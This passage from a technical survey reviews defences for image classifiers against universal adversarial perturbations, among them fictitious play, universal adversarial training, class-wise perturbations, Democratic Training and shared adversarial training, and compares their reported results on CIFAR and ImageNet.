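- The conman looks for the ξₙ that maximises (1/n) · [L(f₀, D_ξ) + … + L(fₙ₋₁, D_ξ)].
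- The classifier looks for the fₙ that minimises (1/n) · [L(f, D₀) + … + L(f, Dₙ₋₁)].

At the end, the defender classifies each input with a network drawn at random from f₀ to fₙ.

In zero-sum games with finitely many moves, the players' average strategies under fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium. There are infinitely many possible networks and perturbations, and training finds only approximately best responses, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) points out that the guarantees of fictitious play depend on the existence of a mixed equilibrium, and calls the procedure impractical for its setting.

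Each perturbation is a single image, so storing them all takes little memory. The networks need much more, the total grows with every round, and all of them must be ready for use at test time. Pérolat and colleagues therefore replace the random mixture with one network, which minimises the average of the losses that the classifiers f₀ to fₙ would each have minimised separately.

This average weights the perturbations unequally, because early data sets appear in the losses of nearly all the classifiers, while the latest appears only in the last. For n = 10, the collection holds the clean data and nine perturbed versions. The formula gives the clean images 36% of the total weight, the oldest perturbation 18% and the newest 0.9%, whereas an equal division would give each data set 10%. If the training followed the formula exactly, it gave very little weight to the perturbations that exploit the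 network's most recent weaknesses.

Replacing the mixture with a single network also removes the protection that came from hiding the choice of network, because a white-box attacker can compute a perturbation for the exact weights in use. In the toy game, the result is 80% again. A real network might resist both directions at once and do as well as the mixture or better, but the theory of fictitious play does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested experimentally.

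Part of the guarantee would still hold if the defender averaged the class probabilities of all the stored networks. Because the loss −log p is convex, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the networks' average loss. Suppose one network gives the true class a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Their average loss is 1.20, while the loss for the averaged probability of 50% is 0.69. This bound holds even if the attacker sees every network. However, it applies to the loss and not to the share of wrong labels, and the defender would still have to store and run all the networks.

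*Randomization matters* uses a real mixture, but of only two classifiers. The first comes from adversarial training, and the second is trained on adversarial examples computed against the first. The paper reports that the mixture is more accurate under attack than the first classifier alone, on both data sets and at every attack budget it tested. This comparison is reliable only if the attacks are strong, which requires them to take both classifiers into account at once.

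### The training procedure

With a single network, the method is not much more complicated than ordinary retraining.

1. Start with an initial network and the clean training images.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of gradient steps on all the data sets collected so far.
3. Compute a new universal perturbation for the current network. Pérolat and colleagues do this by applying projected gradient descent to the average loss on small batches of images.
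4. Measure accuracy on clean images and on images with the new perturbation.
5. Add the data set with the new perturbation to the collection and return to step 2.

Accuracy under attack is measured before each new perturbation enters the training data, so every reported figure is for a perturbation the model has not trained on. However, the same algorithm generates both the new and the stored perturbations.

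According to the main text, a round takes 5,000 steps, but the paper's list of settings has 10,000 for the two CIFAR data sets and 5,000 for ImageNet. At 256 images per step, 5,000 steps process 1.28 million images, which is about one pass through ImageNet or more than 25 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. By comparison, the VGG-F recipe used five passes through ImageNet per round.

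### Results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Pérolat and colleagues compared fictitious play with ordinary training and with per-image adversarial training, which used projected gradient descent and weighted clean and perturbed images equally. They measured accuracy on 10,000 randomly chosen images at a time. They published the results only as curves, with no accuracy numbers in the text, so the comparison below only ranks the methods.

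On CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget was 16 under the maximum norm, and the network was a variant of VGG-16 adapted to small images. Ordinary training had the highest clean accuracy, fictitious play was slightly lower, and per-image training was lowest. Fictitious play did best under a new universal perturbation, while ordinary training did badly. Per-image training provided no robustness at all, which surprised Pérolat and colleagues.

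The experiments on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, used a lower budget of 8 because that was enough to fool the undefended network. Fictitious play kept accuracy under attack almost as high as accuracy on clean images, whereas ordinary training left it low.

On ImageNet they used a ResNet-50 and a budget of 24, more than twice the budget of 10 in the VGG-F experiment. They conclude that the method also makes classifiers robust on large data sets. Without figures, this result is hard to compare with the 76.2% fooling rate for VGG-F, and the two measures also differ.

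They also applied the method to adversarial patches, which replace part of the image instead of making small changes everywhere. The circular patches had a diameter of 0.4 times the image size on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 times on ImageNet, so they covered about 13% and 20% of a square image. Fictitious play again gave higher accuracy under attack than ordinary training, but slightly lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

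These results are more encouraging than those of Hayes and Danezis, whose network remained easy to fool after 20 rounds. It isn't clear that keeping the old perturbations made the difference, though, because Pérolat and colleagues did not compare against the same training with only the latest universal perturbation in each round. They considered computing a new universal perturbation for every batch, but rejected this as infeasible because it takes several orders of magnitude longer than computing a per-image one. Other researchers soon disputed this claim.

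### Why per-image training failed at a budget of 16

The failure of per-image training is odd, because resistance to per-image perturbations should carry over to universal ones of the same size. Pérolat and colleagues explain it by noting that 16 is large compared with the budgets normally used in per-image training. This could mean that such training doesn't work at 16, or that the network was trained at a smaller budget and tested at a larger one. They give no separate budget for the per-image training, so either reading is possible.

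Results at a smaller budget fit the explanation. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with universal perturbations at a budget of 8. A network trained on per-image perturbations from projected gradient descent was 87.25% accurate on clean images and 86.1% accurate under attack, while an ordinary network fell from 95.2% to 9.2%. Shafahi and colleagues agree that per-image training is possible only for small data sets and small budgets, and say they could not use it on ImageNet at the budgets common for universal perturbations.

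But on CIFAR-10, per-image training can work at larger budgets too. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* fine-tuned a ResNet20 on per-image perturbations of various sizes, then searched for the smallest universal perturbation that made the network misclassify 75% of test images. These are the results when clean and perturbed images had equal weight, as in the comparison by Pérolat and colleagues.

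| Budget in per-image training | Clean accuracy | Size needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| 8 | 85.44% | 42.3 |
| 14 | 71.81% | 61.3 |
| 18 | 66.61% | 55.8 |

The networks trained at 14 and 18 lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy but withstood universal perturbations far larger than 16. Even training at 8 raised the required size to 42.3. A stronger attack might lower these sizes, but they are so far above 16 that a large budget alone does not convincingly explain the complete failure in the earlier experiment.

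Starting from a trained network may have mattered. Before adversarial training began, the ResNet20 already classified clean images well, whereas Pérolat and colleagues do not mention training their initial network beforehand. A network that is trained on large perturbations before it has learned the task could easily have more trouble.

### A replication on CIFAR-10

The same paper contains what appears to be the only independent test of fictitious play against universal perturbations. It trained the ResNet20 for 45 epochs and regularly added a new universal perturbation, computed on the entire training set with the DeepFool-based 2016 algorithm. It drew perturbations uniformly from all those collected so far and gave perturbed images a quarter of the total weight. The network, attack algorithm and weighting differed from those in the original procedure, but the trade-off between clean accuracy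 and robustness under the DeepFool-based attack was similar to that in the CIFAR-10 curves of Pérolat and colleagues.

The replication also ran five rounds of the VGG-F recipe and tested all the networks with two attacks. One was a 200-step gradient attack that searched for the smallest successful perturbation. Under this attack, per-image training was strictly better than both fictitious play and the VGG-F recipe, meaning some version of it was more robust without lower clean accuracy, or had higher clean accuracy without being less robust.

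The other attack was the 2016 algorithm at a fixed budget of 20. Per-image training still clearly beat the VGG-F recipe, but the paper claims a win over fictitious play only for its own, stronger method. So fictitious play seems to have done better than a pool of ten perturbations replaced in every round, at least against this attack. Since the 2016 algorithm also produced the training perturbations, some of that advantage may be resistance to one kind of perturbation, which would explain why the advantage mattered less under the gradient attack.

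Fictitious play took 3,840 seconds per epoch on average, compared with 189 for per-image training. At those rates, the full run of fictitious play (45 epochs) takes 48 hours, and that of per-image training (65 epochs) takes about three and a half. Much of the difference probably comes from running DeepFool on the whole training set. Pérolat and colleagues used gradient ascent on small batches, which should be considerably faster, so these figures don't measure how long their own version would take.

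### Keeping many perturbations and revising all of them

A perturbation in the growing collection never changes after being added. Once the network has learned to resist it, further training on it mainly prevents forgetting and does not expose new weaknesses. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) argue in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* that a network can easily overfit to perturbations computed at only a few points during training, and they count fictitious play among the methods with this risk.

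Their alternative also keeps a large collection, but revises it continually. It stores 1,000 patches, each with a randomly assigned target class so that they don't all converge on the same weakness. For each training image, the method draws five patches at random and picks the one with the highest loss. It improves that patch with five gradient steps against the current network and trains the network on the result. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version.

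Metzen and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet with patches that covered about 14% of the image, and took the worst result from four attacks. The network's accuracy was 53% under attack, compared with 59% on clean images. Accuracy under attack was 2% for an ordinary network and 9% for a network trained with a single, constantly updated patch.

A second experiment, on detecting traffic lights, tested the effects of the number of patches and the number of gradient steps per update separately. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed lights and false detections. With one gradient step per update, a collection of ten patches gave a score of 0.27 under attack and a single patch gave 0.17. With three steps per update, the score for ten patches rose to 0.35. Metzen and colleagues did not test fictitious play, and patches differ from faint perturbations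 over the whole image. But adding patches and taking more steps both helped here, which suggests that a collection needs to be varied and to stay effective as the network changes.

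## Updating one perturbation at every training step: universal adversarial training

Pérolat and colleagues rejected computing a new universal perturbation for every batch of training images because it would take far too long. In the same year, Shafahi and colleagues avoided this problem with universal adversarial training, which they published at a conference in 2020. Their method keeps a single perturbation throughout training and updates it at every step. On CIFAR-10, the trained network classified 91.8% of images correctly under a fresh perturbation, compared with 9.2% for an ordinary network. The results on ImageNet were weaker, and later attacks on texture classifiers trained this way were much more effective.

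### The min-max objective and the alternating algorithm

Let w be the network's weights, δ the universal perturbation, ε the perturbation budget and l the loss on one image. Universal adversarial training tries to solve

min over w of max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (1/N) · [ l(w, x₁ + δ) + … + l(w, x_N + δ) ]

Pérolat and colleagues replaced this problem with a simultaneous-move game. Per-image adversarial training has the same form as the original problem, except that each of the N images has its own perturbation.

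Solving the attacker's problem exactly would require a complete attack after every change to the weights. Shafahi and colleagues take only one step for each side. For every batch of training images, their algorithm does the following:

1. Add the current δ to all the images in the batch.
2. Update the weights to lower the average loss on these images.
3. Using the new weights, find the gradient of the average loss with respect to δ, and move every value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
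4. Project δ back into the budget.

Each step in δ is as large as the whole budget. With a maximum-norm budget of 8, a value at +8 drops to 0 if the gradient changes sign and to −8 after another such step, so the perturbation can reverse completely within two batches. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for 80,000 batches of 128 images (about 205 passes through the data), with up to 80,000 versions of the perturbation. The VGG-F recipe, by comparison, used ten stored perturbations for five passes.

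The size of the step matters. Shafahi and colleagues compared accuracy on the training images just before and just after each update of δ. Accuracy dropped visibly with each sign-based update described above, but not with an ordinary gradient step. The network trained with ordinary gradient steps therefore faced only a weak attack and remained relatively vulnerable.

The alternating algorithm doubles the training time because it computes gradients twice per batch, once for the weights and once for the perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues also tested a faster version that obtains both gradients from the same computation and updates the weights and δ simultaneously. This version takes only slightly longer than ordinary training, but each update of δ relies on weights that are one step out of date.

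### The clipped loss

Shafahi and colleagues tested the trained networks by attacking them with a similar procedure. They kept the weights fixed, started with a new perturbation and improved it by gradient ascent on one batch after another. They also changed the loss that the attack maximises.

The usual loss, −log of the probability given to the true class, has no upper limit, so an attack can reach a high average loss by making the network extremely confident in a wrong answer on a few images. Suppose there are ten images and ten classes. Pattern A raises the loss on one image to 50 and leaves the other nine at 0.1, for an average of 5.09. Pattern B raises the loss on all ten images to 3. A loss of 3 means the true class has a probability of about 5%, so another class must have a higher probability and all ten images are misclassified. Pattern B is the better attack, but its average loss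 is only 3.

The clipped loss is min{l, β}, where β is a fixed cap. With β = 9, pattern A's average falls to 0.99 and pattern B's stays at 3, so maximizing the loss now favors B. In tests on Inception-V3 with ImageNet, this cap produced a stronger attack than the unclipped loss. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* introduced a similar cap at about the same time, but set it lower, at −log 0.2, or about 1.6. Pushing the true class's probability below 20% then no longer increases the loss.

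### Accuracy under fresh perturbations

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a wide ResNet and a budget of 8 under the maximum norm. The ImageNet experiments used AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, and a budget of 10. The attack ran on each trained network's own weights, so all the perturbations in this test were fresh.

| Data set and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Difference |
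|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 86.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 1.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% | 7.4 points |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% | 52.5 points |
| ImageNet, universal | 49.5% | 42.0% | 7.5 points |
| ImageNet, universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% | 20.1 points |

On CIFAR-10 the defence was almost complete against this attack and reduced clean accuracy by less than two points. After 20 rounds of retraining on the same data set, Hayes and Danezis's network probably still misclassified 40% to 50% of images under a new attack. The two experiments used different networks and attacks, and universal adversarial training is a full training run rather than a series of short ones. Still, the results suggest that networks can learn to resist new universal perturbations on CIFAR-10, and that much of the earlier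 failure came from how the training supplied perturbations.

AlexNet lost about seven points of clean accuracy and remained somewhat vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet and report an accuracy of 74.43%, compared with 7.23% for an ordinary ResNet-101 under attack. If 74.43% is also the accuracy under attack, as the comparison implies, it is remarkably close to the 76.8% that an ordinary ResNet-152 in the same paper reaches on clean images. But the paper does not give the trained ResNet-101's clean accuracy, so we cannot tell how much the defence reduced it.

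### Why these figures cannot be subtracted from fooling rates

AlexNet's 42.0% accuracy under attack is not directly comparable with VGG-F's 76.2% fooling rate after one round of retraining, because the fooling rate does not include clean errors in the way accuracy does. The trained AlexNet mislabels 58.0% of images under attack, about 18 points below VGG-F's fooling rate. But it already mislabels 50.5% without an attack, so the perturbation adds only 7.5 points.

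Accuracy figures give only bounds on the fooling rate. Let c and a be the fractions of images classified correctly without and with the attack. The predicted label must have changed for at least |c − a| of the images. If c + a is more than 1, at least c + a − 1 of the images were classified correctly both times, so the label changed for at most 2 − c − a of them.

For the CIFAR-10 network, these limits put the fooling rate between 1.7% and 14.7%. For AlexNet, the lower limit is 7.5%, and the upper limit is not useful because the two error rates add up to more than 100%. If the perturbation never corrects a mistake, the 42.0% of images classified correctly under attack must have kept their labels, so the fooling rate is at most 58%. That would be lower than VGG-F's 76.2%, but the networks, attacks and length of training also differ, so the gap does not measure the benefit of updating the perturbation.

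Shafahi and colleagues reported accuracy instead of the fooling rate because the fooling rate rises even when a perturbation corrects a wrong prediction. This is reasonable, but it makes their results harder to compare with those of earlier studies.

### How much the choice of attack matters

Shafahi and colleagues ran their gradient attack and the 2016 algorithm on the same ordinary networks. Both attacks made ten passes through the same 5,000 training images, with a budget of 10.

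| Network | Clean accuracy | Under the 2016 algorithm | Under the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% |

The gradient attack was also about 20 times faster than the older algorithm on InceptionV1 and six times faster on VGG-16. On InceptionV1 it left about half as many images correctly classified, so the older algorithm's fooling rate is again only a lower bound on vulnerability.

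This comparison probably makes the older algorithm look weaker than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported a fooling rate of 79% on GoogLeNet, which leaves 21% of predicted labels unchanged. To leave accuracy at 40.7%, a perturbation that strong would have to correct about two thirds of the network's original errors, which is very unlikely. The run in this comparison must have produced a weaker perturbation, perhaps because it used half as many images or stopped after ten passes. The gradient attack may not be the strongest possible either, since Zhang and colleagues argue that existing universal attacks are weaker than they could be because they optimise the perturbation against fixed versions of the network.

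The gap between attacks also appears on the defended CIFAR-10 network. The 2016 algorithm reduced its accuracy from 93.50% to 93.29%, so the network looked practically immune. The gradient attack reduced it to 91.8%, a drop eight times as large but still very small.

The 2016 algorithm fooled the original VGG-F network on 93.7% of images. After retraining, the fooling rate was 76.2%, or 17.5 points lower. This measured improvement may be too high, because a stronger attack could add up to 23.8 points to the retrained network's fooling rate but at most 6.3 to the original's.

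### Resistance to per-image attacks

Universal adversarial training gives much less protection against an attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each image. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method and 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Training | Universal attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
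| Per-image, with fast gradient sign | 51.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, with PGD | 86.1% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 91.8% | 37.3% | 17.2% |

The universally trained network kept 17.21% accuracy under PGD, while the ordinary network and the one trained with fast gradient sign classified no images correctly. The network trained with fast gradient sign was 95.2% accurate on fast gradient sign images, higher than its 91.42% on clean images, so testing it only against that attack would be misleading.

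Most images thus still have a successful perturbation within the budget, but the attack found no single pattern that works on many of them. One explanation is that training made the vulnerable directions less similar from image to image without moving the decision boundaries very far. The appearance of the perturbations is consistent with this, since those for ordinary networks have clear geometric shapes, while those for the universally trained AlexNet have little structure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how strongly the directions concentrate in a shared subspace for CaffeNet, but nobody appears to have checked the explanation by making this measurement before and after universal training.

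### Can one perturbation keep up with the network?

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, whose method computes perturbations for each batch, questions whether a perturbation that changes only incrementally can keep up with changes in the network's weights. If it falls behind, the network trains against an outdated attack, much as it does with a stored pool.

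On CIFAR-10 the perturbation evidently kept up with the changing weights well enough, because a fresh attack reduced accuracy only slightly. A slow update is also unlikely to be the problem, since the pattern can reverse within two batches. The objection has more support in the low-cost version, which updates the perturbation from weights only one step old and lowered AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 42.0% to 28.3%. Simultaneous updates can also make training less stable for other reasons, so the delay may not explain the whole loss.

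A related problem is that a single perturbation can exploit only one set of weaknesses at a time, and the network may meanwhile lose its resistance to attacks on others, as in the toy game with two directions. Metzen and colleagues' results with patches suggest this too, because a large collection of patches protected the network far better than a single, constantly updated one.

### One perturbation for each class

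A successor to the method addresses this lack of variety. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first measured how a universal perturbation affects each class separately. On an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell in every class except "bird". We would expect this if the perturbation pushed most images towards "bird", because images of birds would then keep their correct label. A network training against that perturbation would get little practice in recognising birds under attack.

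Benz and colleagues therefore keep one perturbation per class, ten for CIFAR-10, and add the perturbation for the true class to each training image. They update the perturbations and the weights together. Choosing the right perturbation requires knowing the image's true class, so an attacker could not use such a set, but a defender has the training labels.

They also reimplemented the original method, whose code was not public, and compared the two at a budget of 8. The attack they used came from a later paper and is also gradient-based.

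| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.2% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | One perturbation | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | One per class | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.9% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | One perturbation | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | One per class | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Ordinary | 97.6% | 49.6% |
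| Ten ImageNet classes | One perturbation | 89.0% | 81.3% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | One per class | 91.0% | 90.4% |

All the networks in the table are wide ResNets. An independent group's reimplementation with one perturbation reached 89.8% on CIFAR-10, roughly confirming the original 91.8%. Using one perturbation per class improved accuracy under attack on all three data sets without lowering clean accuracy. With the smaller ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell slightly on two of the three data sets.

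A possible weakness of the design is that the network could learn to read the label from the perturbation, because during training the perturbation on an image always matches its class. The high accuracy on clean images, which carry no perturbation, is evidence that the network did not rely on this. Attacking the trained network with a newly computed universal perturbation would be a further check. Benz and colleagues probably did this, but they don't explicitly say that they computed the test perturbations on the trained networks. The claim that their CIFAR-10 network is almost immune depends on whether they did.

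### Later attacks on texture classifiers

The most damaging results for universal adversarial training come from networks that recognise materials and surfaces. In *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) attacked four types of texture classifier with GAP, the generator method of Poursaeed and colleagues. Deng and Karam also used their own variant of GAP, tuned to human vision.

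People notice changes in smooth patterns more easily than changes in fine detail, so the variant lets the generator concentrate its changes there. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Each pattern has its own limit, based on the smallest change a person would notice. The variant then relaxes the limits for the fine patterns, in some cases to about three times the noticeable level, and converts the result back into pixel values.

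Deng and Karam retrained the classifiers with universal adversarial training and first tested them on perturbations computed for the undefended networks. They then ran the attacks again on the defended networks, using two of their six data sets, MINC (photographs of 23 kinds of material) and GTOS (31 kinds of ground). The figures are averages over the four classifiers.

| Data set and attack | Clean accuracy | Under old perturbations | Under fresh perturbations |
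|---|---|---|---|
| MINC, GAP | 78.6% | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| MINC, frequency-tuned | 78.6% | 39.0% | under 6% |
| GTOS, GAP | 73.3% | 66.1% | 51.8% |
| GTOS, frequency-tuned | 73.3% | 64.8% | 39.5% |

On MINC, a new frequency-tuned perturbation reduced the defended networks' accuracy to barely above the 4% or so expected from guessing. This attack does not stay within the maximum-norm budget of 10, so part of its success may come from larger changes to individual pixels. However, GAP stays within that budget and still reduced accuracy to 17.7%.

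These results show that constantly updating the perturbation during training does not guarantee robustness to a new one. They are less conclusive about the method itself, because Deng and Karam do not give the budget or length of the defensive training. If they trained with a smaller budget than they used for the attack, we would expect some failure. The type of image may also matter, because a texture classifier depends on fine, repetitive detail across the whole image, and a universal perturbation consists of similar detail. It may be hard to make such a network less sensitive to the perturbation without also making it less sensitive to the texture, though Deng and Karam did not test this.

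### Democratic Training and its test with fresh perturbations

A more recent defence does not use universal perturbations during training. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) observed in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that these perturbations make a few neurons dominate the network's later layers. They measure this with entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each neuron's share of the layer's activity after rescaling. Four equally active neurons have an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a share of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. In a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the entropy was 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for images with a universal perturbation.

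Democratic Training fine-tunes a trained network on at most 5% of the original training data. For each image, it searches within the budget for a perturbation that lowers the entropy of a late layer. It then trains the network to classify both the clean and the perturbed image correctly. It recomputes these per-image perturbations for the current weights throughout fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues tested targeted attacks, first with perturbations made before fine-tuning, then with new ones from the same algorithm. The table gives the targeted success rate, excluding images that already belong to the target class.

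| Network and data | Before | After, old perturbations | After, fresh perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 (objects) | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT (satellite images) | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |

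Averaged over the six networks, the attack's success rate fell from 77.0% to 2.6% with old perturbations but only to 23.6% with fresh ones. Accuracy under attack was 66.5% with old perturbations and 48.6% with fresh ones. Even with fresh perturbations, the defence cut the success rate by more than two thirds while lowering clean accuracy by about two points, but it looks much stronger in the main results because they use the old perturbations.

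The paper also describes an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to keep the entropy normal. This attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of images after fine-tuning, but it also appears to have used old perturbations. In its simplest setting, which ignores entropy, it is the same attack as in the table, and its success rate on ResNet-50 was 0.1%, close to the 0.2% for old perturbations and far below the 11.5% for fresh ones. Sun and colleagues do not report an attack that uses fresh perturbations and also tries to keep the entropy normal.

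Sun and colleagues also compared Democratic Training with retraining on a stored pool of ten targeted perturbations, added to half of the images as in the VGG-F recipe. This retraining used the same small amount of data, and the target class was known in advance. The attack still succeeded 22.3% of the time, and clean accuracy did not fall. They describe no new attack on the retrained networks, so newly computed perturbations might have succeeded more often.

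Democratic Training is less effective when the attacker is not targeting a particular class. Untargeted perturbations, apparently also generated before the fine-tuning, still changed 30.0% of labels on average and 55.9% on VGG-19. Sun and colleagues attribute this to untargeted perturbations affecting entropy differently than targeted ones, since the entropy of clean and perturbed images did not clearly differ on VGG-19.

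Another line of work tries to avoid depending on particular attacks. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) trains networks so that one can prove a limit on the damage from any universal perturbation within the budget. Earlier certified training aimed at perturbations tailored to each image, a harder requirement that lowered accuracy on clean images. The paper reports better clean accuracy when the proof only has to cover attacks that use the same perturbation on every input.

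## Computing new perturbations for every batch: shared adversarial training

Shared adversarial training computes new perturbations for every batch, whereas universal adversarial training keeps one perturbation and adjusts it at every step. Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi, Thomas Brox and Jan Hendrik Metzen introduced the method in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, released in 2018 and published at a conference in 2019. In their CIFAR-10 tests, it beat both retraining on a pool of ten patterns and fictitious play, and each epoch took far less time. It did much worse in a later test with adversarial patches.

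### The overfitting explanation

Earlier defences fine-tune a network on universal perturbations from a stored pool, a generator or earlier rounds, and this collection stays fixed while the weights change. Mummadi and colleagues argue that these defences brought small gains because the network probably overfits to the collection.

They don't test this directly, because they report the retrained network's errors on fresh perturbations but not on the stored ones. Their evidence is that networks trained on constantly recomputed perturbations did better. But those networks also trained on far more perturbations, from a different algorithm and for more epochs, and any of these differences could have helped. Hayes and Danezis's experiment is more direct evidence, because their network resisted nearly all of the current generator's images and then failed against the next generator. To isolate the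 cause, one could run shared adversarial training twice, once as designed and once reusing the first epoch's perturbations in every later epoch.

Computing a true universal perturbation for every batch takes too long, because the search needs many images to find a pattern that works on new ones. Shared adversarial training uses a substitute that is faster to compute.

### Three risks and their order

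The argument for the substitute compares three kinds of average loss, or risk. Let L(x, y) be the network's loss on image x with true label y, E the average over the data, and S the set of permitted perturbations, which includes zero.

- Expected risk: ρ_exp = E[ L(x, y) ]. This is the average loss on clean images.
- Universal risk: ρ_uni = max over ξ in S of E[ L(x + ξ, y) ]. The attacker picks one perturbation for all images.
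- Adversarial risk: ρ_adv = E[ max over ξ in S of L(x + ξ, y) ]. The attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image.

For any network, ρ_exp ≤ ρ_uni ≤ ρ_adv. The proof is short.

1. With ξ = 0, the average loss is ρ_exp. The universal attacker may choose zero, so the maximum cannot be lower than that.
2. Let ξ* be the best universal perturbation. A per-image attacker may add ξ* to every image, which gives an average loss of exactly ρ_uni.
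3. That attacker can then replace ξ* on any image where another perturbation gives a higher loss. Each replacement raises the average, so ρ_adv is at least ρ_uni.

Here is an invented example with four images and two possible patterns. The entries are losses.

| Image | No perturbation | Pattern A | Pattern B | Worst for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
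| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The expected risk is 0.2, the universal risk is 1.1 (from pattern A), and the adversarial risk is 1.6.

Ordinary training lowers the expected risk, but this does not limit the universal risk. Per-image adversarial training lowers the adversarial risk, which is an upper bound on the universal risk. This bound may be very loose, in which case the network loses clean accuracy by learning to resist combinations of perturbations that no universal attacker could use.

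### One perturbation for a group of images

Shared adversarial training divides each batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group. Mummadi and colleagues call the group size "sharedness". In the example, if images 1 and 2 form one group and images 3 and 4 another, pattern A causes the highest average loss on the first pair, 1.6, and pattern B causes the highest on the second, 1.4. The average over both pairs is 1.5, between the adversarial risk of 1.6 and the universal risk of 1.1.

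The same thing happens whenever groups double in size. Take a large group with its best shared perturbation and split it in half. If both halves keep that perturbation, the loss does not change, and if each half may choose its own, the loss can only rise. Writing ρ(s) for the risk with groups of s images and d for the batch size, this gives

ρ_adv = ρ(1) ≥ ρ(2) ≥ ρ(4) ≥ … ≥ ρ(d) ≥ ρ_uni

The last step holds because the best universal perturbation could be used for every batch, so choosing the best one for each batch separately cannot give a lower average loss.

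For a batch of 64 images, three group sizes work out as follows.

| Group size | Perturbations per batch | Images per perturbation | Upper bound on universal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | Loosest, equal to the adversarial risk |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Same or tighter |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | Tightest for this batch size |

Even the single perturbation in the last row is not a proper universal perturbation, since it only has to work on the images in its batch. The chain also assumes that the search finds the best perturbation for each group. If the search stops early, the loss it finds may be lower than the true universal risk, and reducing that loss then doesn't guarantee a low universal risk.

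### The training loop and the capped loss

The procedure starts from a network already trained on clean images. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Divide the images into groups and give each group a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of a capped loss for every image, and average the gradients within each group.
3. Move every value of the group's perturbation by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, then cut it back to the budget.
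4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times. On CIFAR-10 there were four repetitions, with a step of half the budget.
5. Add each perturbation to all the images in its group.
6. Update the weights to lower σ times the loss on perturbed images plus 1 − σ times the loss on clean ones.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 128 images for 65 epochs. Groups of 64 give two perturbations per batch and roughly 50,000 over the whole run, compared with ten per round in the VGG-F recipe. Training with larger groups takes essentially no more computation than per-image training, because both need one gradient per image at every step.

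The cap in step 2 works like the clipped loss of Shafahi and colleagues, which stops a few very confident mistakes from dominating the search. Once the probability of an image's true class falls below 20%, that image's gradient is zero, so the other images in its group determine the next step. The model can still classify an image at the cap correctly, since 19% may be the highest of ten class probabilities.

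### Robustness as the smallest successful budget

Most of the earlier experiments fixed a perturbation budget and measured the error rate. Mummadi and colleagues mostly fixed the error rate, at 75%, and looked for the smallest budget, measured in the maximum norm, at which a universal perturbation reaches it. They used a binary search between 0 and 255, with ten halvings that narrow the answer to a range about 0.25 wide.

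On CIFAR-10, each attack took 200 gradient steps against the trained network's own weights, using 16 images per step. The perturbations were fresh, but a better attack might succeed with a smaller budget. The error rate includes mistakes on clean images, so a less accurate network starts closer to 75%, which slightly disadvantages defences that reduce clean accuracy.

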